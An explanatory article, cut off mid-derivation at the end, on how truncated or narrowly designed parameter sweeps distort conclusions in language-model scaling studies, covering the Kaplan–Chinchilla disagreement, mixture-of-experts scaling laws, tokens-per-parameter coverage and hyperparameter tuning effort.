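# How truncated parameter sweeps mislead conclusions in language model experiments

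## What is a parameter sweep, and how can its range mislead?

In a parameter sweep, researchers run the same experiment at different values of a chosen variable. Language model researchers use sweeps to learn how large a model should be, how long it should train, or how much text it needs to write while working on a problem. They plot each run's result against the variable and draw conclusions from the curve, such as that performance has levelled off, that one method beats another, or that an ability appears once models pass a certain size.

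Such conclusions often cover settings that were not run. If each run costs ten times as much as the one before, the last costs about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together, so researchers tend to stop when the money runs out, even if the curve is still changing. A sweep is truncated if it stops short of the range its conclusion covers or leaves gaps in it. The same runs can therefore be a complete sweep for a claim about small models and a badly truncated one for a claim about large models.

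### Runs, tokens and loss

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are short words or parts of longer ones. One common tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, averages about 4.57 bytes of English per token, or between four and five letters, according to Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's parameters as the numbers inside it that it learns from data. In "parameter sweep", the word more loosely means anything the experimenter varies, so "swept variable" is a safer name.

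Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. For ordinary models, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses this rule. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations and has a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

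The usual measure during training is the loss. At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of e^3, or about 20, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. It does not directly measure how well the finished assistant writes code or answers questions.

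The University of Michigan's *AI Literacy Glossary* defines hyperparameters as "configuration settings chosen before training that influence how a model learns." The learning rate, which matters most below, is a multiplier that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Another hyperparameter is the batch size, the amount of data in each step. The random seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data, so a new seed repeats the run with different random choices. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) defines a run as one training job at a given model size, number of training tokens, learning rate, batch size and seed. A sweep is then a set of such runs over a grid chosen in advance.

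A real grid can be small. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes one for a 124-million-parameter model, with three learning rates, two schedules for lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, and two versions of the training code. Running each of the 12 combinations with six seeds gives 72 runs.

### Straight lines and S-shapes

Swept variables often span several powers of ten. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for analysing scaling experiments, draws learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01. On a linear axis, the values between 0.001 and 0.01 would take up nine-tenths of the length. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so each tenfold step takes up the same length.

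With both axes logarithmic, a power law, y = a·x^b, becomes a straight line. Most scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute, are power laws with a floor added:

L(X) = L∞ + A·X^(−α)

Here X is the resource, A and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains however large X grows. Only the excess above this floor follows the straight line. Each tenfold increase in X multiplies the excess by 10^(−α). If α is 0.1, ten times the resource leaves 79% of the excess, and halving the excess takes about 1,000 times the resource. Zhao and Ren place the line between the floor at large amounts of data and a plateau at small amounts, where the model can do little more than guess and adding data changes the result little. The fitted exponent describes the interval that the runs covered, and it can change with a different model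 family or training recipe.

Percentage scores follow a different curve because they cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, they tend to form an S, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found this pattern in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the same shape to pass rates in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The curve's three main constants are its ceiling, steepness and midpoint. Most of the paper's fits begin only after about 1,500 hours of chip time, so even a careful study with a good formula covers a limited range of compute.

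### One curve, three conclusions

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic. Suppose that a model's success rate on some set of tasks depends on its token budget, the most tokens it may read and write while attempting one task, in this way:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 6)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the budget. At a million tokens x is 6 and the model succeeds half the time. The curve is invented (real cases follow later), and it has no noise in it. Three teams each try three budgets.

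| Token budgets tried | Success | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3, 10^4, 10^5 | 0.2%, 1.8%, 12% | Almost no ability |
| 10^5.5, 10^6, 10^6.5 | 27%, 50%, 73% | Steady gains |
| 10^7, 10^8, 10^9 | 88%, 98%, 99.8% | A plateau |

All nine measurements are correct, and each conclusion accurately describes its own window. Errors arise when a team extends its conclusion to budgets it did not try. The middle team, which gains 23 percentage points with every half-step, might extend that trend in a straight line. The line gives 96% at 10^7 tokens, where the true figure is 88%, and an impossible 119% at 10^7.5. The low team might underestimate the model and dismiss it, or overestimate it by assuming that the almost sevenfold growth in its last step will continue. That assumption gives 79% at a million tokens, where the true figure is 50%, and over 500% at ten million.

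The edge slope, the rate at which the result is still changing at the last value tested, distinguishes the low window from the high one. At 10^5 tokens the curve is rising by about 21 points per tenfold increase, and at 10^9 by about half a point. The low team could have avoided misleading readers by reporting "12%, and still rising fast". But a small edge slope doesn't prove that the curve has levelled off. If the low team had stopped at 10^4 tokens, the slope would have been 3.5 points, which is easy to dismiss even though the curve's midpoint is at 100 times as many tokens.

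### Settings under study, nuisance settings and fixed settings

The logistic example varies only one thing, but a real training run has dozens of settings, and how a researcher handles the others determines what the curve means. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, sorts hyperparameters by their role in the experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are the ones whose effect the experimenter wants to measure; in a sweep, this is the swept variable. Nuisance hyperparameters are of no interest in themselves, but the experimenter must retune them at each value of the swept variable for the comparison to be fair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout.

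In Google's example, a researcher wants to know whether a network with more layers makes fewer errors. The number of layers is under study. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value generally depends on the architecture, so a single value might suit the shallow network and hurt the deep one. The activation function, a formula applied inside each layer, can stay fixed if earlier experiments showed that the best choice does not depend on depth, or if the researcher is content with a conclusion about that one activation function. These roles depend on the question, so another experiment might study the activation function itself.

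Every fixed setting is therefore a condition on the conclusion. "Deeper networks make fewer errors" means "deeper networks make fewer errors with this activation function, this data and this optimizer." Usually the conclusion also holds under other settings, but sometimes it doesn't. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When one set of answer pairs was swapped for another, with the same starting model and tests, the ranking of the learning rates reversed. A recommendation based only on the first dataset would have been wrong for the second, though a single pair of datasets can't show how common such reversals are.

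The units used to state a result can also depend on a setting that was held fixed. A well-known rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models with tokens of different average lengths and found that the best ratio stays nearly constant in bytes of text per parameter, while the ratio in tokens shifts with the tokenizer. All of their runs, from 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, used the same learning rate and batch size, so some models probably trained further from their best settings than others. That does not overturn the finding, but readers should keep it in mind.

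Tuning every hyperparameter is impractical. Trying every combination of five values for each of three nuisance hyperparameters takes 125 runs for every value of the swept variable. Google advises fixing a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is less burdensome than searching over its values, but warns against fixing one that interacts strongly with the variable under study. Its example is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best strength typically depends on model size, so we learn little from comparing model sizes at a single strength.

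### Ways to truncate a sweep

A truncated sweep can miss the rise by stopping too low, as the low team's did, or by starting too high, as the high team's did. In the second case, the team may conclude that the variable hardly matters, even though it has a large effect at lower values. Wide spacing can also mislead. Two runs on the same curve, at 10^4 and 10^8 tokens, give 1.8% and 98%. These endpoints cover nearly the whole rise, but the result looks like a sudden jump, and the data fit a jump at any budget in between just as well as a gradual climb.

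Truncation can also occur in a variable that isn't plotted. Suppose a team compares a small and a large model, trying the same four learning rates on each. If the small model does best at the second rate and the large one at the lowest, the large model might do better at a rate the team didn't try, so the comparison is unfair to it. A best value at the edge of the search range is a warning sign, and Google recommends widening the range until the best value is no longer near the edge. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* similarly cautions that a best value at the edge of its own grids may not be the true optimum.

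Two variables that always move together are harder to spot, since each may cover a wide range. Take a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β, and suppose that every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, so that D = 20N. If the two exponents are equal, the formula collapses to

L = L∞ + (A + B/20^α) / N^α

The runs determine only the sum in the brackets, and infinitely many pairs of A and B give the same sum. These pairs fit the data equally well but give different predictions for a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter. If the exponents differ, the two terms can be separated in principle, but this is difficult in practice when the exponents are close and the data are slightly noisy. The remedy is to vary the number of tokens per parameter across runs, as the title of *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*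 (2026) suggests. Researchers sometimes tie two variables together on purpose. *ScAn-Bench* computes each batch size from the number of training tokens using a published formula, which saves runs but makes it impossible to measure the separate effect of batch size.

The last kind of truncation comes from the limited range of the test itself. Suppose the model in the logistic example is tested on 100 tasks. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it has about a 78% chance of solving none of them, in which case the score cannot distinguish that budget from one of 100 tokens. At the top, a model that solves 99.8% of these tasks and a far more capable one both score about 100. The resulting flat stretch is a saturation artifact, caused by the test's limited range rather than a limit in the model. The team needs harder tasks. Extending the range of the swept variable won't remove the flat stretch, because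 a score that never falls and has a ceiling must eventually flatten.

### Noise and metrics are separate problems

Noise is the variation between runs that should give the same result. In the 72-run experiment of *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.006 nats. Repeating a run with the same seed on a different machine changed the loss by 0.01 to 0.02 nats midway through training, so fixing the seed does not remove all the noise. Google distinguishes this variation between repeated runs from random variation in the hyperparameter search, where two searches of the same space can settle on different values. A study with one seed per setting does not measure the variation between repeated runs.

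Running more seeds reduces noise but doesn't fix truncation. The low team could repeat its three budgets a thousand times and only learn more precisely that the answers are 0.2%, 1.8% and 12%. The same 72-run experiment gives another example. One version of the training code froze part of the model from step 150 of 500. In pilot runs, this change raised the loss by 0.097 nats at the end of training, 16 times the scatter between seeds. At an earlier cutoff, it had raised the loss by 0.002 nats, a third of the scatter. Extra seeds at that cutoff would have measured the 0.002 more precisely, but only a longer run would show the larger increase.

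A badly chosen metric, by contrast, can distort the results of a sweep even when it covers the whole range without noise. Zhao and Ren consider a task of r steps in which the model gets each step right with probability q. If the grader gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is q^r, which can rise sharply even when q improves smoothly. With ten steps, raising q from 50% to 90% lifts the score from 0.1% to 35%, and raising q to 99% lifts it to 90%.

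The plateau in the logistic example also disappears if the team counts failures. Over the three highest budgets, the failure rate drops from 12% to 1.8% to 0.25%, roughly sevenfold each time. Fogelson and colleagues note that a bounded score often has a closely related unbounded one, such as the number of nines in a reliability of 99.9%. The right choice depends on the use. Someone who needs a model to pass a fixed test will gain almost nothing beyond 10^8 tokens, while someone running a million tasks a day will care about failures falling from 18,000 to 2,500. A team that kept its models' outputs can switch metrics without new runs, but it needs new runs to fill in a missing part of the range.

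## Why have scaling-law studies given conflicting advice?

With a fixed compute budget, a laboratory can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. It can usually do only one run at full size, so its researchers fit a scaling law to small runs and extrapolate. Two well-known studies, from 2020 and 2022, used this method but recommended very different splits between model size and text. Later work traced most of the disagreement to the small end of the 2020 sweep. Similar problems have turned up in advice about model architecture and in how researchers choose which runs to fit.

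### The best split of a compute budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on finite data. Fitting this law to their runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

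Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so choosing N under a fixed budget also settles D, at C/(6N). Substituting this into the law gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where its slope in N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters and 1% more data would lower the loss equally. Solving for N gives the compute-optimal size:

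N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. If β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly, so data has to grow faster than the model. A and B don't affect these growth rates, but they determine how large the best model is at a given budget.

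### Kaplan's answer and Chinchilla's

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, who built the Chinchilla model to test their result, found C^0.50. With 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan's exponent gives a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times the data, so the number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of 24. With Hoffmann's exponent, model size and data both grow about 32-fold, so the ratio stays constant.

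Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the development of large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on about 0.5 tokens per parameter.

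Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They then used as much compute as had gone into Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The two models also differed in their optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, so model size and training data may not explain the whole gap. In a smaller, better-controlled test, they trained two models with 10^21 operations each and the same batch size and learning rate. The model with 2.80 billion parameters reached a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion, which is close to the size that Kaplan's law recommended.

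These tests favored Chinchilla's split but didn't explain why Kaplan's team had found a different one. Hoffmann and colleagues offered two reasons. The first was that Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for models of every size, lowering the rate gradually until about 130 billion tokens. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a shorter run whose learning rate has already come down, so short training looked worse than it was. The second was that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann's team saw a slight curve in the relation between compute and the lowest loss, so small models and large ones gave different projections.

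Kaplan and colleagues warned that their trends must eventually fail, because their law for compute, extended far enough, predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They estimated that the contradiction would appear at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. But their advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and data was already wrong well below that size.

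### Small models that are mostly embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues counted only the parameters outside the embeddings, which are tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, because models of different depths then fell on a single line. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) worked out what Chinchilla's law would look like if parameters were counted this way over Kaplan's range, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

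They began with a formula for the missing parameters. As a model gets wider and deeper in proportion, its embeddings grow with its width, while the rest grows with the cube of its width. Using the list of Chinchilla's models, they estimated

N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N now excludes the embeddings. By this formula, a model with 768 non-embedding parameters has about 435,000 in total, so embeddings make up 99.8% of it. At 1.5 billion the share is 3.5%.

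Next they put this expression into Chinchilla's law, excluded embeddings from the compute as well, and solved for the best model size, which no longer follows a power law. They then simulated training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's range, found the best size at each level of compute, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes, as Kaplan's team had done. The exponent was 0.74 with Chinchilla's published constants and 0.78 with constants from a later reanalysis of the same data. Without the embedding adjustment, the same constants imply exponents of 0.46 and 0.51, respectively.

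Leaving out embeddings exaggerates how fast small models grow. Under Pearce and Song's formula, going from 1 million to 10 million total parameters multiplies the non-embedding count by about 340, while going from 1 billion to 10 billion multiplies it by 10.4. Compute is proportional to size times data, so the exponent measures how much of the growth in compute comes from size. Exaggerating the growth in size moves the exponent towards 1.

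The distortion also varies with model size within Kaplan's range. With the reanalyzed constants, the local exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises almost to 1 near 2 million parameters, and falls to 0.53 at 1.5 billion. A single line fitted to all the sizes does not show that the largest models would have come close to Chinchilla's rule.

Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The full count gave Chinchilla's answer even with models this small, so small model size alone does not explain the conflict.

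### Correcting the sweep one setting at a time

The simulation shows that the counting method could have caused the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the question experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approximating Kaplan's setup and correcting it step by step. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

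| Setup after each change | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer by size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

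The last layer of a language model scores every token in the vocabulary, which here has about 50,000 tokens. Kaplan's formula left out this layer's compute. In Porian's models, the omission removes 94% of the smallest model's parameter count but only 8% of the largest model's.

The warmup problem also affected small models most. Kaplan's learning rate rose over 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens. For many of the smaller compute budgets, the best training length would have been about that long or shorter, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warmup. This inflated the measured optimal number of tokens at small budgets. That number then grew slowly as compute increased, so most of the extra compute appeared to be best used for larger models. Porian's team instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

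The last correction was to the optimizer settings. Kaplan's batches held about 524,000 tokens, so a small model with a small compute budget trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues swept batch sizes and learning rates on models of up to 108 million parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for larger models.

Their own sweep was too narrow at first. They used AdamW, which scales its steps by a running average of squared gradients. The hyperparameter β2 sets how far back this average reaches. They began with β2 fixed at 0.95, which averages over roughly the last 20 steps, and small batches gave poor results because their gradients are noisy. When they added 0.99 and 0.999, which average over roughly 100 and 1,000 steps, small batches improved and clear trends appeared. If they had tested only 0.95, they might have concluded that small batches work poorly for small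 models.

With these corrections, the law predicted a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size at Chinchilla's budget, about 23,000 times the largest budget in the fit. However, Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla's rule recommends, which could have biased the result toward that ratio. They think this is unlikely because their untuned settings had already favored long training for small models, so further tuning there would probably have gained little.

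### Where the diagnoses differ

Both teams blame Kaplan's counting, but they disagree about how much it explains. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap to counting over a range of small models. On RefinedWeb, Porian's correction for the last layer accounts for 0.13 of a total fall of 0.34, shortening the warmup for 0.10, and tuning the optimizer for 0.07. These shares might have been different if the team had made the corrections in a different order.

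The teams were also explaining different exponents. Kaplan's team got 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute the runs would have needed with more efficient batches. Porian's reproduction starts near 0.88, while Pearce and Song try to explain 0.73. Porian's team also got close to 0.73, reaching 0.717 with a tuned optimizer, the old counting method and the long warmup. In their account, the long warmup contributes even to the adjusted exponent, but Pearce and Song reach 0.73 without it.

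Later experiments give little support to Hoffmann's explanation based on learning-rate decay. In Porian's experiments, matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 with no decay at all. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, switching from Kaplan's schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies that it should fall. Decay is still good practice because it lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets, but it has little effect on the best split between model size and data. Warmup is also part of the schedule, so Hoffmann's team could be considered partly right, although the evidence they showed varied only the decay. Their suspicion of small models has more support.

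All the confirmed errors were large for small models and shrank as models grew. If Kaplan's method had undercounted every model by the same percentage, the fitted line would have shifted without changing its slope. Because the error depended on model size, it changed the slope, and extrapolating to larger models magnified the mistake. This invalidated the advice on how to split the compute budget, but not the finding that loss falls smoothly with size, data and compute.

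### The limits of Chinchilla's rule

Chinchilla's rule may itself hold only over a limited range. Hoffmann's team noted that curvature in their results might mean the optimal models at large budgets are even smaller than the rule predicts. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that Chinchilla's formula fits best near the middle of the sizes used to fit it and worse at both ends. They attribute this to the formula's data exponent, β, which is the same for models of every size. In their formula, Farseer, the benefit of extra data depends on model size. Farseer's average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for Chinchilla's formula, when they extrapolated to larger models, larger datasets and combinations off their grid.

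Li's team estimates that about 20 tokens per parameter is right for budgets of 10^20 to 10^21 operations, and that the best ratio is higher for larger budgets. The team also left embeddings out of the parameter count and used a warmup of 2,000 steps for every model, two choices similar to Kaplan's. These choices probably don't explain Li's result, because they made the best model size appear to grow too fast in Kaplan's study, and Li's result goes the other way.

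The rule also covers only how to get the lowest pretraining loss from a given training budget. Porian and colleagues point out that including the compute needed to run the finished model favors smaller models trained for longer.

### Mixtures of experts and a fixed training length

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token uses all of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative versions of some layers, known as experts, and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters with hardly any extra compute per token. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, examined whether this advantage lasts as models grow. They trained 168 models, using three routing methods and between 2 and 512 experts, along with dense models for comparison. Leaving aside a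 correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law was

log L = a·log N + b·log M + c·log N·log M + d

where M is the number of experts and N is the number of parameters that each token uses. The benefit of adding experts depends on b + c·log N. Since b came out negative and c positive, the benefit shrinks as N grows and disappears at log N = −b/c. For the best routing method, this cutoff was 937 billion parameters. For the other two, it was 85 and 83 billion.

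Clark's team trained every model on 130 billion tokens. That is 100 tokens per parameter for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but it would be about 0.14 for a model at the 937-billion cutoff. With so little data per parameter, the data term dominates the reducible loss, so adding parameters of any kind helps little. The shrinking benefit of experts may therefore have reflected a growing shortage of data.

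The cutoffs are also very sensitive to the fitted constants. For the method with a cutoff of 85 billion, the rounded constants printed in the paper (b = −0.126 and c = 0.012) give a cutoff of about 32 billion instead.

Clark and colleagues wrote that the cutoffs depend heavily on the number of training tokens and should rise with it, and they recommended routing for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. A month later, Hoffmann's team, which shared several members with Clark's, noted that Clark's study might have underestimated the benefit of experts because it used a fixed number of training tokens.

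Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, traced the predicted reversal to this fixed training length and to another fixed setting, the size of each expert. Designers usually made each expert as large as the layer it replaced. Krajewski's team varied this with a quantity they called granularity, G. At G = 4, they split each expert into four smaller ones and sent each token to four of these, so the number of parameters in use stayed the same but the router had more combinations to choose from. They ran over 100 experiments with 16 to 130 billion tokens and values of G from 1 to 16, and fitted

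L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N now counts all the parameters outside the embeddings, including those of the idle experts. When they chose the best size, training length and granularity for each budget, the advantage of experts grew with scale. At 10^20 operations, a mixture-of-experts model matched a dense one trained with 20 times the compute. Beyond 10^25 operations, the predicted saving was over 40 times.

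The second figure is a long extrapolation. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, and training it on 130 billion tokens would have taken about 2.9 × 10^21 operations even if every token had used every parameter. So 10^25 operations is at least 3,000 times the compute of their largest run. The widening gap also depends partly on small differences between fitted exponents. Under a law of this form, the excess loss at the best split falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). At a fixed granularity, ignoring the compute used for routing, their constants give an exponent of 0.0645 for mixture-of-experts models and 0.0632 for dense ones. The evidence that experts help is therefore stronger than the evidence that their advantage keeps growing.

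Later work has mostly dropped the fixed training length. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, and Clark's is the only one that leaves out the number of training tokens. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites experiments beyond 50 billion parameters in which mixture-of-experts models matched or exceeded dense ones at similar or lower compute. These models are still smaller than the lowest of Clark's cutoffs, so the experiments do not directly test the reversal he predicted. Clark's finding that experts help at the sizes his team tested still holds, but the cutoffs apply, if at all, only to models trained on 130 billion tokens.

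### Sweeps with one ratio of tokens to parameters

Kaplan's and Clark's teams got distorted results because they fixed some settings for every model. Training every model in a sweep at Chinchilla's recommended 20 tokens per parameter can also mislead researchers. That ratio may be good for training one model, but using it throughout a sweep is a poor way to fit the scaling law. The sweep can barely separate the coefficients A and B when the exponents α and β are close, as they are in Chinchilla's fit.

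When D = 20N, the loss from finite size falls as N^(−0.34) and the loss from finite data as N^(−0.28). Their ratio changes by only 15% when N increases tenfold, so a fit with a higher A and a lower B can predict almost the same losses. The table compares Chinchilla's constants with an altered set in which A is 50% higher, B is 43% lower and E is 0.055 higher.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Loss, Chinchilla's constants | Loss, altered constants |
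|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 | 3.486 | 3.486 |
| 316 million | 20 | 2.954 | 2.950 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 2.580 | 2.580 |
| 1 billion | 200 | 2.325 | 2.436 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 3.065 | 2.855 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the losses predicted by the two sets of constants differ by at most 0.004 nats, which is comparable to the variation between random seeds. At other ratios, they differ by 0.1 to 0.2 nats. With the altered constants, the best model at every budget is also 4.8 times as large as with the original ones.

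*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, by Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), analyzes this problem for four scaling laws. They measure it with a condition number, which compares the best-determined combination of A and B with the worst-determined one. At a condition number of 100, the worst combination is ten times as uncertain as the best. With a single tokens-per-parameter ratio, the condition number grows as 1/(α − β)^2, so it is very large when the exponents α and β are close. For Chinchilla's law and the model sizes in their experiments, the condition number was between 1,000 and 10,000.

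Varying the ratio is not enough if the values lie close together. The authors derive a threshold that researchers can check before training anything. If k stands for each ratio in the sweep and κ for the largest acceptable condition number, the sweep passes when

variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))^2 / κ

A sweep with a single ratio of tokens to parameters has zero variance, so it always fails. When β = 0.28 and κ = 100, runs split evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter have 1.22 times the required variance and pass. Runs split between 20 and 100 have only 0.48 times the required variance and fail. Adding ratios in between lowers the variance, so the spread matters more than the number of ratios.

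The threshold is approximate because it treats α and β as nearly equal and ignores the model sizes. For the ten model sizes the authors used, the sweep at 20 and 100 has an exact condition number of 80, which is acceptable. They therefore recommend calculating the exact value for any planned sweep.

The authors applied the threshold to 24 published designs that fitted a law in both size and data and had recoverable ratios. Eleven passed and 13 failed, including three that used a single ratio. Hoffmann's design, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily. Most of the failures missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. The authors interpret this to mean that the split between size and data is poorly determined, not that the fits are useless.

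They also trained about 1,900 models on five collections of text. One design used 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so its ratios ran from about 0.2 to 55. The narrow design fitted its own training runs better, but the varied design predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On the Wikipedia data, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, where C is compute, and the varied design implied C^0.68. These exponents differ by more than Kaplan's and Chinchilla's do. Neither is reliable, since the fit to the varied design put the irreducible loss at zero, the lowest value allowed.

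The 1,500 comparisons behind the 97.3% figure are not all independent, because they come from 50 combinations of text, law and training stage, each fitted 30 times from different starting points. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. It won 72.1% of comparisons on held-out runs that extended the narrow design's own pattern, and 98.7% on the rest. When Kricheli and colleagues gave both designs the same number of runs and considered only narrow designs that fell short of the threshold, the varied design won 68.5% of comparisons for Chinchilla's law. On two specialized collections of text, it won only about half.

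These models all had between 5 million and 77 million parameters. The paper also reanalyzed ten public sets of training results to include larger models. With a target condition number of 100, varied subsets of the runs did better in 50% of comparisons overall and in 47% of those from the five sets containing only fully trained models. None of the subsets with at least a billion parameters used a single ratio, so the case the mathematics covers remains untested at that size.

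## Can one method beat another only because the search stopped early?

Researchers usually judge two training methods by the best runs they found for each. If they tuned one method more thoroughly, or if the other is harder to tune, the ranking may reflect the search more than the methods. Even with perfect tuning, the ranking can change with larger models, longer training or more attempts at each problem.

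### Small models need the most tuning

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues measured how many hyperparameter combinations researchers must try before a scaling law shows up in small models. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly drawn combinations, fitted a law to the best runs at each size, and tested it on models of 67 to 268 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, no usable law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

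Tuning mattered more than any other choice Lourie's team examined. For example, six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. This doesn't show that Kaplan's method of counting was sound, because the team judged each law by how well it predicted the loss, not by the split it recommended between model size and data. Their smallest models were also thousands of times larger than Kaplan's.

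Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a share p of combinations is that good, the chance of finding at least one in k random draws is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Four draws therefore succeed 28% of the time at 4 million parameters and 73% of the time at 134 million. For a 95% chance, a researcher needs 37 draws at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

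So a search that tries few settings leaves most small models well above their best loss, while most larger models get close to theirs. The fitted curve then falls too steeply, and extrapolating it to large models predicts losses that are too low. Porian and colleagues had encountered a similar problem when they found that the optimizer needed different settings at different model sizes.

The threshold of 0.1 bits per character is also loose. With a tokenizer that averages 4.57 characters per token, it equals about 0.32 nats per token, while competing methods often differ by a few hundredths of a nat or less. A search that is good enough to find a scaling law may still be too coarse to rank two methods.

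### Testing whether a search has finished

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derived a test from the shape of the loss around the best settings. Close to the optimum, the loss behaves like the bottom of a bowl, so it rises with the square of the distance. To stay within ε of the best loss, a setting must lie within a distance proportional to √ε along every hyperparameter that matters. If γ of them matter, the share of random draws that qualify is proportional to (√ε)^γ. Written out in full,

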